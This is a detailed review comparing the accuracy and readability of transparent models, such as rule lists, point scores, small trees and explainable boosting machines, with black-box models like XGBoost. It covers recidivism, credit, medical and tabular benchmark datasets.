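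Wang and colleagues report that data-entry errors appear to be common in COMPAS calculations and can raise or lower a score. CORELS doesn't use the 137-question COMPAS questionnaire, so these errors would reduce only the measured accuracy of COMPAS. A court should count this against COMPAS, since such a long questionnaire creates many opportunities for mistakes. But the errors aren't evidence about whether complicated models predict better.

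The outcome is also an imperfect measure of reoffending, because a new charge isn't proof of a new crime and depends partly on whom the police arrest. Both models are tested against this outcome, but only CORELS was trained on it. If local policing varies consistently with age and criminal record, the CORELS rules could reflect that pattern.

Both faults probably favour CORELS, and correcting them might put COMPAS slightly ahead. I would be surprised if either correction turned the tie into a large gap, but none of these studies measured the effect. The human experiments and Wang's Florida results can't settle the question either, because they use records from the same county.

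### Black boxes trained on the same people

Three studies come closer to the real question, because the researchers trained black boxes and transparent models on the same records.

In *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015) used records of 33,796 prisoners released in 15 states in 1994 to predict six outcomes over three years, from any arrest (59% of prisoners) to an arrest for murder or manslaughter (0.7%). Their transparent model, SLIM, is a scoring system with at most eight conditions, each worth between −10 and 10 points. It predicts an arrest when the total passes a threshold.

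The team compared the methods at many trade-offs between catching re-offenders and wrongly flagging others, because a parole board may tolerate more false alarms than a sentencing judge would. Support vector machines (classifiers that separate two groups by the widest possible gap), boosted trees and ridge regression were about equally accurate throughout. SLIM was "often" as accurate as the best black boxes, while CART and a similar tree method were not.

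All the methods received the same 48 yes/no inputs, which might have limited the black boxes. The team checked this by adding continuous variables. Most methods' results changed little, although one support vector machine improved by 7.7% on fatal violence. A more basic limit is that the records had no employment history and almost nothing on education, so even a complex model had little or no such information to use.

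Wang and colleagues had newer data and much larger numbers in one of their two locations. They predicted six types of re-offending over six months and two years, and tuned most of the models by cross-validation. These are the AUCs for re-offending of any kind within two years:

| Model | Broward County (1,954 people) | Kentucky (250,778 people) |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Random forest | 0.658 | 0.753 |
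| Explainable boosting machine | 0.664 | 0.751 |
| Logistic regression on thresholded features | 0.651 | 0.748 |
| CART tree | 0.613 | 0.746 |
| Logistic regression | 0.670 | 0.745 |
| Public Safety Assessment | 0.605 | 0.711 |
| RiskSLIM scoring system | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| COMPAS | 0.631 | – |

The Public Safety Assessment is a published point score that several states use. RiskSLIM is a successor to SLIM that gives probabilities.

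Ordinary logistic regression scored highest on the Broward County data. Wang and colleagues class it as a black box because it can use many inputs, but anyone with the weights can follow its calculation. Random forest and XGBoost both scored below the explainable boosting machine. The order of the leading models means little, because scores had a standard deviation of about 0.02 across folds.

The Kentucky figures are far more precise, with standard deviations of 0.003 or 0.004. XGBoost came first on all twelve Kentucky problems, beating the best transparent model by 0.4 to 1.5 AUC points. The problems involve the same people, so they aren't twelve independent tests, but such a consistent lead is unlikely to be chance. The lead is small, however. The two-year gap in the table is 0.8 points, which means XGBoost puts about eight more pairs in the right order out of every 1,000 pairs of a re-offender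 and a non-re-offender. Tuning might narrow the gap, since the team tried only one group of settings for the explainable boosting machine in Kentucky, where training was slow.

Very short models lost more accuracy. The Kentucky scoring system adds one point at two prior arrests, another at three and another at five. Its AUC is 5.1 points below XGBoost's. The Broward version also has three conditions, and its AUC is within a point of COMPAS's but 4.6 points below logistic regression's. Wang and colleagues didn't test CORELS, so these results are only indirect evidence about rule lists, but they show that a three-line model can match COMPAS and still predict much less accurately than the best model available.

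### Georgia parole data show a larger gap

Black boxes don't consistently outperform transparent models in the wider literature. Travaini, Pacchioni and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, reviewed 12 studies of re-offending and found that logistic regression and its variants were most often the best model, followed by random forests. But this ranking doesn't show how large the gaps between models were, and one study outside the review found a fairly large gap.

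*Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models* (Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) used data on 25,835 people whom Georgia released on parole between 2013 and 2015. Within three years, 58% had re-offended. The researchers tuned eight models and tested them on 7,807 held-out people. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.74. LASSO, the better of their two transparent models, had an AUC of 0.77 and an accuracy of 0.71, and a decision tree with 64 end points had 0.74 and 0.69.

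A three-point difference in accuracy amounts to about 230 people in this test set, several times what chance would explain. The researchers conclude that there are trade-offs between accuracy and transparency, and for these models they are right. But complexity alone didn't produce the advantage, because their neural network's AUC was 0.76, slightly below LASSO's.

The comparison didn't include an additive model, which might have recovered some of the gap between LASSO and XGBoost. On the FICO data, simply thresholding the inputs raised the accuracy of logistic regression by about the size of that gap.

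The gap of four AUC points could also be smaller if the models used only facts known at release. The two most important features in the decision tree were the share of days a person had a job while on parole and the number of jobs held per year. A parole board can't know either when deciding whether to release someone. These features may also partly reflect the outcome they are supposed to predict, because someone who goes back to prison early has less time to find work. All eight models had access to them, but a flexible model may make better use of them, which could account for some of the gap.

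## Do additive models keep up with gradient boosting?

On the FICO loan data, additive models predicted about as well as XGBoost. In Kentucky, an explainable boosting machine (EBM) scored 0.8 AUC points lower than XGBoost at predicting re-offending within two years. Results on dozens of other datasets are more mixed and seem to depend mostly on whether the inputs affect the outcome separately or in combination.

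### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

An additive model with pair terms has the form

$$g(\hat y)=\beta_0+\sum_{i} f_i(x_i)+\sum_{(i,j)\in P} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a baseline, each $f_i$ is the curve for one input, and each $f_{ij}$ is a surface for two inputs from a list of pairs $P$, which may be empty. The link function $g$ leaves the prediction unchanged when the outcome is an amount, and converts a probability to log-odds when the outcome is yes/no, as in logistic regression.

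Statisticians first drew the curves with splines, which are pieces of polynomial joined end to end. *GAM(e) Changer or Not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022) notes that later work found splines too smooth for many real datasets. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke tried small decision trees instead in 2012, and with Hooker they added pair terms in 2013. The open-source toolkit InterpretML made the EBM, a version of this model, widely available in 2019.

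Suppose an EBM predicts how many bicycles a hire scheme rents out in a given hour. It starts by predicting the overall average for every hour. It then fits a tiny tree to the errors, using only the hour of day. The tree might split the day at 6 a.m., with rentals averaging 150 below the overall average before then and 50 above it afterwards. The EBM adds a small fraction of this correction to its curve for the hour. If the fraction is 0.01, the curve moves down by 1.5 before 6 a.m. and up by 0.5 afterwards.

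Next it fits a tree to the remaining errors using only the temperature, then one using only the humidity, and so on through all the inputs. It repeats this cycle hundreds or thousands of times. Because the steps are so small, a pattern that two inputs share is not attributed entirely to one of them. Finally, the program adds up all the trees that used the hour to get a single stepped curve. It repeats the whole process on several random samples of the data and averages the curves.

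To choose the pair terms, the program freezes the curves and tests how much each pair of inputs could reduce the remaining errors. The test uses a crude model that cuts each input once, making four regions. The program keeps the best pairs and boosts again with small trees that can use both inputs of a pair. A reader can view each finished pair term as a heat map.

### What separate curves miss

Here are some invented average rentals for the bicycle scheme:

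| | 8 a.m. | 2 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Working day | 400 | 200 |
| Weekend | 100 | 300 |

The morning is busier on working days, and the afternoon is busier at weekends. If the four cells are equally common, both hours average 250, so the best additive model has a flat curve for the hour. It predicts 300 for any working day and 200 for any weekend day, and it is wrong by 100 in every cell. Someone reading the flat curve would also wrongly conclude that the hour doesn't matter.

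A single pair term fixes this by adding 100 on working-day mornings and weekend afternoons and subtracting 100 in the other two cells, which makes all four predictions exact. Gradient boosting gets the same result without anyone having to choose pairs, because a tree can split on the type of day and then on the hour.

Pair terms can only approximate interactions among three or more inputs. For example, if rain removed the weekday commuter peak but left weekends alone, the effect of the hour would depend on both rain and the day of the week. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) states that additive models perform worse on data dominated by such higher-order interactions, but remain competitive on tabular data, especially in small datasets.

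### Early comparisons, and two large datasets where additive models lost

In 2012, Lou's team used random forests as the expected upper limit on accuracy and linear or logistic regression as the lower limit. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) reports that the most accurate additive models were those whose curves came from boosting small, averaged trees. It also reports that Caruana and colleagues found additive models with terms for pairs of features competitive with random forests and neural networks in domains with "a moderate number of *semantic* features". Rudin similarly limits her claim to structured data with meaningful features.

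*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) tested nine methods of building generalized additive models (GAMs) on ten datasets of 500 to 250,000 cases, from healthcare, criminal justice, finance and retail. The EBM, one of its variants, and XGBoost with trees at most three levels deep had the best average results. Four of the additive methods had average AUCs within 0.2% of one another. The EBM did well in this comparison, but a fixed limit of three levels isn't necessarily the best XGBoost setting for every dataset.

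Additive models did less well on some larger datasets. *NODE-GAM* (2021), which introduced an additive model built from neural versions of decision trees, also found that additive models with pairwise interactions were about as accurate as black boxes on its smaller datasets. But on two of its six datasets with more than 500,000 rows, Higgs (simulated particle collisions) and Year (dating songs from their sound), an unrestricted neural tree ensemble called NODE beat every additive model "substantially". The paper suggests that both datasets contain important interactions among three or more inputs. On a third large dataset, with 2,000 inputs, the EBM could not run on a machine with 120 GB of memory.

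Other neural designs have performed less well. A neural additive model trains a small separate neural network for each input, and Zschech and colleagues found that it overfitted badly at default settings. *ProtoNAM* (2024) acknowledges that additive models built from boosted trees still predict better than neural ones, and *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) says that modern additive models often lag behind XGBoost. Both papers propose neural designs of their own, so neither has an obvious bias toward tree-based models.

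### Twelve datasets, then twenty

Zschech and colleagues wanted a comparison that wasn't run by the developers of one of the models. They compared five additive or near-additive models with logistic or linear regression, decision trees and four black boxes on twelve datasets, including the FICO file. They used five-fold cross-validation and mostly default settings, and gave the EBM ten pairwise interaction terms.

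The seven classification tasks were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged cases that are truly positive with the share of positive cases that are flagged. The largest gap between the best transparent model and the best black box was 0.012, which occurred on two tasks. In predicting whether water is safe to drink, a neural network scored 0.646 and an additive model called GAMI-Net scored 0.634. With 3,276 water samples, chance could easily produce that gap. In predicting whether airline passengers were satisfied, XGBoost scored 0.963 and the best transparent model scored 0.951. That gap is very unlikely to be noise, because the dataset has 103,904 passengers.

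The airline gap also makes additive models look too good, because the 0.951 comes from ExNN, a network that mixes all the inputs together before fitting any curves. Zschech and colleagues say its output is "hardly interpretable" with many inputs. The models with readable curves did no better than ExNN, so their deficit was at least 0.012.

For the five regression tasks, Zschech and colleagues report the root mean squared error (RMSE), a measure of typical error that gives large errors more weight. The EBM was the best transparent model on all five tasks and the best model overall on two. Its worst result was on real bike-rental data, where its RMSE was 0.060 against 0.041 for XGBoost. That is about 46% larger, a difference that anyone running the rental scheme would notice. Zschech and colleagues describe scores like these as very close, but the gap of 0.019 is small because they had converted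 the targets to a common format, apparently a scale from 0 to 1.

Much of the same group then ran a bigger study, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024), which compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on twenty tabular datasets. This time they tuned the models with an extensive search of 68,500 runs, or about 245 for each model on each dataset. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data.

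One convincing tie would be enough to refute a strict trade-off between transparency and accuracy, and the FICO data nearly provided one. But a tie wouldn't show how often additive models match boosting. The 68,500 runs make it less likely that a model lost because of poor settings, but they cover only twenty datasets, so the measured frequency with which additive models fall short depends on how those datasets were chosen.

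Average ranks, a common summary in these benchmarks, have a related problem because they ignore the size of the gaps between models. A model that comes second by 0.1% gets the same rank as one that comes second with an error 50% larger than the winner's. In *NODE-GAM*, the winner depended on the summary used. The new model had the better average rank, but the EBM had the better score on a scale that reflected the size of the gaps. For someone choosing a model, the gap on data like theirs matters more than either average.

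Zschech and colleagues had made a stronger claim in 2022, calling these models a "technically equivalent but ethically more acceptable alternative" to black boxes, but their own bike-rental result contradicts it.

### Two additive designs from 2026

Atsushi Koike of Tohoku University thinks existing additive models are too complicated to read. In *BAM* (2026), Koike proposes a bivariate additive model in which each term is a single smooth hill or valley over two inputs. Training picks the input pairs and the position, height and width of each hill or valley.

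His small example uses three terms to predict who survived the *Titanic*. They raise the odds for women in first class, lower them for adults in the lower classes, and raise them again for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger, the terms add 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097 to a baseline of −0.010. The total is about −1.92, which corresponds to a 13% chance of survival. The term for age and class accounts for nearly all of that total.

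Koike compared a version with 15 terms against other models using five-fold cross-validation. The table shows results for four of his six datasets. The first three columns give RMSE, where lower is better, and the last gives AUC.

| Model | California house values | Bike rentals per hour | Wine quality | Income over $50,000 (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.728 | 141.9 | 0.755 | 0.907 |
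| EBM without pairs | 0.550 | 99.8 | 0.698 | 0.928 |
| BAM, 15 terms | 0.589 | 66.0 | 0.721 | 0.912 |
| EBM with pairs | 0.462 | 49.4 | 0.667 | 0.929 |
| XGBoost | 0.469 | 40.6 | 0.633 | 0.928 |

Adding pair terms halved the EBM's error on bike rentals, as one would expect if the best hour for renting depends on the day, but the error is still 22% higher than XGBoost's. The EBM with pairs matches XGBoost on California house values and is about 5% worse on wine. On income, even the EBM without pairs matches XGBoost. BAM's error is higher than XGBoost's by 26% on houses, 62% on bikes and 14% on wine. Koike ran XGBoost at its default settings, so tuning it might widen these gaps.

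*FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) simplifies the model in another way. For classification, it keeps at most two cut-offs per numerical input, one for unusually low values and one for unusually high ones. A case that passes a cut-off gets a flag with a set weight, and the model adds up the weights. On liver-disease records, for example, it flagged bilirubin of 5.94 mg/dL or more, and 58% of the flagged patients had the most advanced stage of disease, compared with 35% overall.

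They tested the method on nine datasets, each split at random 1,000 times:

| Dataset | XGBoost | EBM without pairs | FlagGAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (AUC) | 0.866 | 0.855 | 0.848 |
| Breast cancer (AUC) | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Heart disease (AUC) | 0.908 | 0.895 | 0.880 |
| German credit (AUC) | 0.815 | 0.792 | 0.775 |
| Income over $50,000 (AUC) | 0.928 | 0.921 | 0.912 |
| Bank marketing (AUC) | 0.821 | 0.807 | 0.801 |
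| Ames house prices (RMSE) | 0.116 | 0.128 | 0.142 |
| California house values (RMSE) | 0.462 | 0.552 | 0.585 |
| Wine quality (RMSE) | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.686 |

XGBoost beats both additive models on all nine tasks. FlagGAM scores 0.4 to 4.0 AUC points lower than XGBoost on the classification tasks, and its errors are 5% to 27% larger on the regression tasks. The EBM is closer, scoring 0.1 to 2.3 AUC points lower than XGBoost.

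The results for these two designs come from their inventors, who have an interest in making them look good. Yet both report losing to XGBoost on most or all of the data shown here, which makes the direction of the result easier to believe. I'd be more careful with the EBM's figures, since it is a rival in both papers. Zhao and Welsch tuned XGBoost but ran the EBM at its default settings without pair terms, to keep it comparable with their own model. On California house values, that choice probably explains the whole gap between the EBM and XGBoost, because the EBM with pairs in Koike's test had an error of 0.462, the same as Zhao and Welsch's tuned XGBoost.

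The German credit result is also somewhat doubtful. The Duke team's additive model did slightly better than XGBoost on a similar dataset, and the sample has only 1,000 applicants, which repeated splits don't increase.

One of Zhao and Welsch's side experiments helps explain why FlagGAM is less accurate than XGBoost. They gave FlagGAM's flags to a random forest, which can combine them freely. On German credit the AUC rose from 0.775 to 0.807, and on California house values the error fell from 0.585 to 0.515. Both models had equally coarse inputs, so adding the flags up separately seems to account for more than half of FlagGAM's deficit against XGBoost on these two datasets, and reducing the inputs to flags for the rest.

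Zhao and Welsch also argue that their model handles bad data better. When they deleted half the entries in the test records of three datasets, FlagGAM's AUC fell by 0.039 on average, the EBM's by 0.052 and XGBoost's by 0.056. But XGBoost started from a higher average score on clean data, and subtracting the losses still leaves it slightly ahead on the damaged records, at about 0.830 to FlagGAM's 0.825.

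### How many plots can a person read?

The accurate versions of these models can be very large. By default, Koike's EBM could use five pair terms for every input. With the 13 inputs of the bike data, that allows 13 curves and 65 heat maps, or 78 plots. With the 11 inputs of the wine data, it allows all 55 possible pairs. An EBM for bike rentals with only the 13 curves is much easier to read, but its error is 99.8, compared with 49.4 for the larger model. Quoting the larger model's accuracy alongside the readability of the smaller one would be misleading.

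Additive models become harder to keep both accurate and readable as the number of inputs grows. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) describes neural additive models that select a limited set of inputs from thousands. On two datasets with more than 4,000 inputs, the versions limited to 500 were the most accurate additive models without pair terms, but few people will study 500 curves. The versions limited to 50 did worse than other additive models.

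A reader of the large bike-rental model can still add up the 78 contributions to a forecast and get exactly the number the model predicts, but may not notice that one of the plots is wrong.

Researchers disagree about whether the individual plots are readable. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) reports Caruana and colleagues' argument that pair terms remain intelligible because people can view them as heat maps. Koike finds the EBM's curves and contours too irregular to check against expert knowledge, even after he cut the number of pairs for the *Titanic* data to half the number of inputs. He based this judgement on looking at the plots himself and didn't test it on readers.

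Zschech and colleagues also judged the plots by eye, using the effect of age on income. The spline rose smoothly from about age 30 to 50, the EBM's curve had many sharp jumps, and the neural additive model's was so jagged that they couldn't produce a comprehensible plot. However, *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models with similar accuracy can look very different, so a user may be able to choose a more legible one with little loss of accuracy.

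User studies would be better evidence than either side's impressions. Zschech and colleagues cite two. Hohman and colleagues (2019) built a visual tool to examine how data scientists work with the curves, and Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied how data science professionals use additive models and after-the-fact explanations of black boxes. A loan officer or a judge may find the plots much harder to read than these specialists do, so success with specialists wouldn't show that the people who act on the forecasts can follow the plots.

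Koike's design gives at least a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost when there are fewer plots to read. On bike rentals, going from as many as 78 plots to 15 raised the error by about a third, from 49.4 to 66.0.

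## What accuracy do short rules, small trees and point scores give up?

Models that fit on a page are much easier to use than an additive model with 78 plots, but the shortest have lost accuracy in the comparisons so far. The loss depends on the model's length, the data and how thoroughly the fitting program searched.

### One feature at a time

Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested one of the smallest possible models. His program, 1R, builds one rule per feature, which predicts the most common class among the training cases with each value of that feature. 1R then keeps the rule with the fewest training errors. Before building the rules, it divides numerical features into intervals, each with a minimum number of cases from one class, so that a rule can't memorise individual cases.

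Holte compared 1R with C4, a leading decision-tree program of the time, on 16 datasets. He trained both on a random two-thirds of the cases, tested them on the rest, and averaged 25 repetitions. These are the accuracies for eight of the datasets, with the accuracy of always guessing the commonest class for comparison:

| Dataset | Commonest class | One-feature rule | C4 tree | Features C4 checks per case |
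|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional votes | 61.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% | 1.4 |
| Iris species | 33.3% | 93.5% | 93.8% | 1.9 |
| Heart disease | 54.5% | 73.4% | 73.6% | 2.7 |
| Mushrooms | 51.8% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 1.6 |
| Breast cancer | 70.3% | 68.7% | 72.0% | 0.9 |
| Glass types | 35.5% | 53.8% | 63.2% | 5.1 |
| Soybean disease | 36.2% | 81.0% | 97.5% | 2.0 |
| Chess endgames | 52.2% | 67.6% | 99.2% | 4.5 |

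Over all 16 datasets, the one-feature rule was 5.7 points less accurate on average, or 3.1 points excluding chess and soybean. On the votes, iris and heart disease datasets, one feature provides nearly all the accuracy. On glass and chess, using more features raises accuracy well beyond the one-feature level.

Some of the small gaps are misleading. On breast cancer, the rule was less accurate than always guessing the most common class and the tree was barely more accurate, so their similar scores mainly show that neither program learned much. On mushrooms, the gap is only 1.6 points, but the tree made no mistakes, and a mistake here can mean classifying a poisonous mushroom as edible.

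Holte judged that nine of the 16 datasets were, or very probably were, representative of problems that arise in practice. Only chess and soybean seemed to have been engineered to make learning easy, and 1R did worst on those two. He conceded that the collection left out hard problems, such as predicting a protein's structure from its sequence. Most of the datasets were also tiny by current standards, with fewer than 500 cases in 12 of the 16.

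Two years later, Nevill-Manning, Holmes and Witten (1995) still called 1R "surprisingly effective on the standard datasets" in *The development of Holte's 1R Classifier*. But they also extended it to handle features that look irrelevant alone and matter a great deal in combination, which a one-feature rule cannot use.

C4 also produces a single tree that a person can follow, so Holte measured only the accuracy lost by shrinking a readable tree to one question. Forests beat single trees on Breiman's data, which suggests that C4 often fell short of the accuracy that was possible.

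### Searching for the best small tree

C4 and CART grow a tree from the top, choosing the split that looks best at each step and never revising it. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) introduced GOSDT, a program that searches for the tree that minimizes the sum of training error and a penalty for each leaf (end point).

Each split divides the cases into two groups, and finding the best subtree for either group is a smaller version of the original problem. Different series of splits can lead to the same group, so GOSDT stores each group's solution and reuses it. It also keeps a lower limit on the error of any subtree for a group. If the limits for a split's two groups add up to more than the error of the best solution so far, it drops the split, much as CORELS drops rule lists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) shows a CART tree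 with 16 leaves and a GOSDT tree with nine for Monk 2, a classic test problem.

Numerical features make this search very slow, because every gap between two neighbouring values is a possible cut. McTavish, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles*, shorten it by first training boosted trees and keeping only the cuts those trees use. They then remove the least important cuts until the boosted model's training performance starts to fall. GOSDT also stops searching for a better subtree for a group once the current one predicts that group as well as the boosted model does.

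McTavish and colleagues report that the resulting trees match the accuracy of black boxes "in many cases". They also prove a guarantee:

$$\text{error}(t^*)-\text{error}(T)\le\lambda\,(H_{t'}-H_{t^*})$$

Here $T$ is the boosted model, $t^*$ is the best small tree on the remaining cuts, $t'$ is any single tree that reproduces the predictions of the boosted model refitted to those cuts, $H$ is a tree's number of leaves and $\lambda$ is the penalty per leaf. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.005, the smallest tree that reproduces the refitted model's predictions has 30 leaves, and the best small tree has 10. Under the guarantee, the small tree can have up to 10 percentage points more error than the boosted model. Like the proof for CORELS, the guarantee covers only the training cases.

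Another of their theorems shows that a depth of 15 is enough to make single trees at least as flexible as 100 boosted trees of depth three, but a tree that deep can have 32,768 leaves. The bound is conservative, and many datasets won't need nearly that much flexibility. On datasets that do, a tree small enough to fit on a page will lose accuracy.

Searching more thoroughly for the best tree seems to reduce tree size more than it improves predictions. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared GOSDT with ordinary greedy trees, at most six levels deep, on 79 classification datasets. The greedy trees were slightly more accurate, and the GOSDT trees were much smaller. On the FICO data, the shallow optimal tree that Davis and colleagues tested closed only about 40% of the performance gap between the single cut-off and the neural network.

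### Adding a few small trees together

A single tree is also an inefficient way to represent effects that add together. Suppose a patient's risk rises by one unit if she is over 60, and by another unit if she both smokes and has high blood pressure. Two trees with three splits in total can express this as a sum. One tree needs at least five splits, because it must split on smoking and blood pressure separately for older and younger patients. Merging trees multiplies their leaf counts, so combining three unrelated trees of four leaves each into one generally takes 64 leaves.

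*Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* (Tan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called FIGS based on this idea. At each step, FIGS either splits a leaf of an existing tree or starts a new tree, choosing the single change that most reduces the errors left by the current sum of trees. It stops at a preset number of splits, and its prediction is the sum of one leaf value from each tree.

Tan and colleagues plotted the accuracy of FIGS against its number of splits on six classification and nine regression datasets, and compared it with a black box, a random forest of 100 trees. With fewer than 15 splits, FIGS had a higher AUC than the forest on a credit dataset of 30,000 people and a recidivism dataset of 6,172. On a diabetes dataset of 768 people, FIGS did very well with fewer than ten splits, but more splits made it worse on new cases. They don't claim that FIGS beat the forest on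 diabetes or the other three classification datasets.

These are among the best results for any model that fits on a page, but the forest may have been a weak baseline, as Duke's may have been on the FICO data. The only setting Tan and colleagues report for it is the number of trees, and they used default settings for all methods in a later experiment.

A later experiment removed the limit on splits and averaged 100 FIGS models. The average beat XGBoost by 0.015 AUC and the random forest by 0.013, but nobody could read a hundred sums of trees, so the averaged model is also a black box. It is more relevant here that gradient boosting did worse than CART when limited to the same small number of splits. Boosting seems to lose most of its advantage when it can make only a few corrections.

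The choice among small models can also matter a lot. Tan and colleagues fitted rules for spotting neck-spine injuries in 3,313 children, 540 of whom had one. When a model had to catch at least 94% of the injuries, FIGS correctly cleared 33.8% of the uninjured children and CART cleared 13.7%. When it had to catch at least 92%, the two were almost level, at 39.1% and 38.6%. The comparison did not include a black box. The models had between two and 16 splits, a realistic limit for medicine, since 93% of 643 popular decision tools on the website MDCalc have no more than 16.

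### From five lines to a probability

Point scores are older than machine learning, and people have often made them by rounding the weights of a logistic regression. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) explains why this works badly. Rounding the weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which drops half the features and gives the first the same weight as the third. Multiplying the weights by three before rounding gives 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0, which is much closer to the original proportions.

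SLIM and RiskSLIM, the programs in the recidivism studies, choose whole-number points directly. RiskSLIM searches for the score with the lowest sum of log loss and a penalty for each condition. It divides the possible scores into ever smaller sets and discards those that can't contain the best one. The number of sets still to check can grow exponentially with the number of features.

FasterRisk gives up the proof that its score is the best possible and works in three stages:

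- It builds up a logistic regression one feature at a time, keeping the ten best partial models at each step and all weights between −5 and 5.
- It swaps single features in and out to collect other models that fit nearly as well.
- It tries about 20 multipliers on each model and rounds the weights one by one, each time choosing the weight and direction that should do least damage.

One of its scores predicts whether a breast lesion is malignant, for patients who are having a biopsy:

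| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 |
| Irregular shape | 4 |
| Circumscribed (sharply defined) margin | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 |
| Age 60 or over | 3 |

A 65-year-old with an oval lesion and a sharply defined margin scores 3 − 2 − 5 = −4. The conversion to a probability is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}+w_0)/m}}$$

where $w_0$ is a baseline and $m$ is the multiplier. The published risk table implies that $w_0$ is −2 and $m$ is about 3.27. Her exponent is therefore 6/3.27, or 1.83, and her risk is 13.8%. A 50-year-old with an irregular lesion and neither kind of margin scores 4 and has a risk of 64.8%. The printed card is slightly cruder than the model. It gives 71.4% for every score of 5 or more, although the formula gives nearly 90% for the maximum of 9.

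This score has an AUC of 0.853 on held-out patients. A second five-line score, which replaces the oval shape with a cut-off at age 45, has an AUC of 0.859. A hospital could choose between them on medical grounds.

Liu and colleagues tested FasterRisk on six datasets, including the COMPAS and FICO data. FasterRisk had a higher test AUC than RiskSLIM, by a large margin on those two, and giving RiskSLIM an hour instead of 15 minutes didn't change the result. Within 15 minutes, RiskSLIM couldn't finish any FICO model with more than one feature or any COMPAS model with more than two. So the weak RiskSLIM results that Wang and colleagues got in Broward County and Kentucky may be partly due to an incomplete search, and a better program might have found more accurate scores of the same length.

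These tests compared FasterRisk only with other methods of making point scores, so they don't show how close its accuracy comes to that of boosting. The recidivism studies are better evidence on that. SLIM's scores with eight conditions often matched the best black boxes, whereas three conditions were clearly too few in Kentucky. The two studies used different people and different measures, so they can't show exactly how accuracy changes with the number of conditions, but they suggest that a few extra conditions can be worth including.

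### Sixteen methods and 216 datasets

Most of these results come from the inventors of the methods, but Billa and colleagues had no method of their own to promote. They took a public collection of 450 datasets and removed synthetic data and problems with more than two classes, leaving 137 regression and 79 classification datasets. They tuned every method on each dataset and tested it by four-fold cross-validation.

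The study counts sixteen methods, nine for regression and seven for classification. Four appear in both groups, so twelve are distinct. None is a black box of the kind at issue here; a random forest appears only as a tool for predicting which method will perform best. The study therefore ranks transparent models against each other but doesn't compare them with boosting or neural networks. Its conclusion that modern interpretable methods can achieve "competitive predictive accuracy" has to rest on other research.

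In classification, the explainable boosting machine had a slight lead and naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class, did badly. The other methods' results overlapped too much to rank them reliably. Billa and colleagues tried to predict the winner from properties of the data, such as the number of cases and how far the classes overlap, and mostly failed. This is a good reason to try several small models on a new classification problem. Their accuracy on that problem may differ even if their averages are similar, because a method can do much better than another on some datasets and much worse on others.

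They also found that some interpretable models take longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". GOSDT took about 100 times as long as an ordinary tree, and a neural additive model called IGANN took longest of all. But LASSO, which produces short linear models, was among the fastest methods.

The ranking was much clearer for regression. The explainable boosting machine came first, followed by a group containing symbolic regression, IGANN and a polynomial model, with single trees and linear models further down. Symbolic regression searches for a formula, such as $y = 2x_1 + \log x_2$, without fixing its form in advance, and favours short formulas. Its scores were not significantly different from those of the explainable boosting machine, even though its formula may fit on one line.

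An earlier benchmark, SRBench (La Cava and colleagues, 2021), does compare symbolic regression with boosting. Billa and colleagues cite it for the more modest finding that symbolic regression predicts better than linear regression, which their own results also support.

Symbolic regression did best on small datasets and ranked lower as the number of cases grew. Extra training time didn't help. Billa and colleagues noticed that the formulas stayed very short even on large datasets. They suspect that the program's strict bias toward short formulas kept it from using finer patterns the additional data could have supported.

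## Where do transparent models rank on large tabular benchmarks?

Billa and colleagues compared transparent models only with one another, and many of the other comparisons so far came from people with their own model to promote. The large tabular benchmarks help with both problems. Their organisers mostly wanted to compare neural networks with boosted trees, and included a few transparent models as well.

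Boosted trees led large tabular benchmarks for years. In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux reported the advantage of tree-based models in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* In 2023 Duncan McElfresh and colleagues compared boosted trees with deep learning on a larger collection of datasets, and CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, ranked first. So until recently, a transparent model that matched boosted trees was about as accurate as the best black box available.

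### TabArena's 51 datasets

*TabArena* (2025) introduced a public leaderboard that its maintainers keep updating. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks for it and kept 51, each with between 500 and 250,000 training rows. According to *Position* (2026), 30 have a yes/no outcome, eight have several classes and 13 have a numeric outcome. The 51 include the FICO loans, the German credit file and the airline passengers.

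The benchmark's first version had 16 models, including linear or logistic regression and the explainable boosting machine (EBM). The organisers tested most models with their default settings and 200 random alternatives, and used cross-validation to choose among them. The EBM's developers supplied the range of settings to search, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain its results. Several organisers helped develop neural models on the list, including the one that ranked first.

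Each model's best score usually comes from a weighted average of many differently tuned copies. This makes an EBM somewhat harder to read. When the copies predict amounts, their average is still additive, so a reader could merge their curves. For yes/no outcomes, averaging the copies' probabilities produces a model that is no longer additive, because the conversion from log-odds to probabilities isn't linear.

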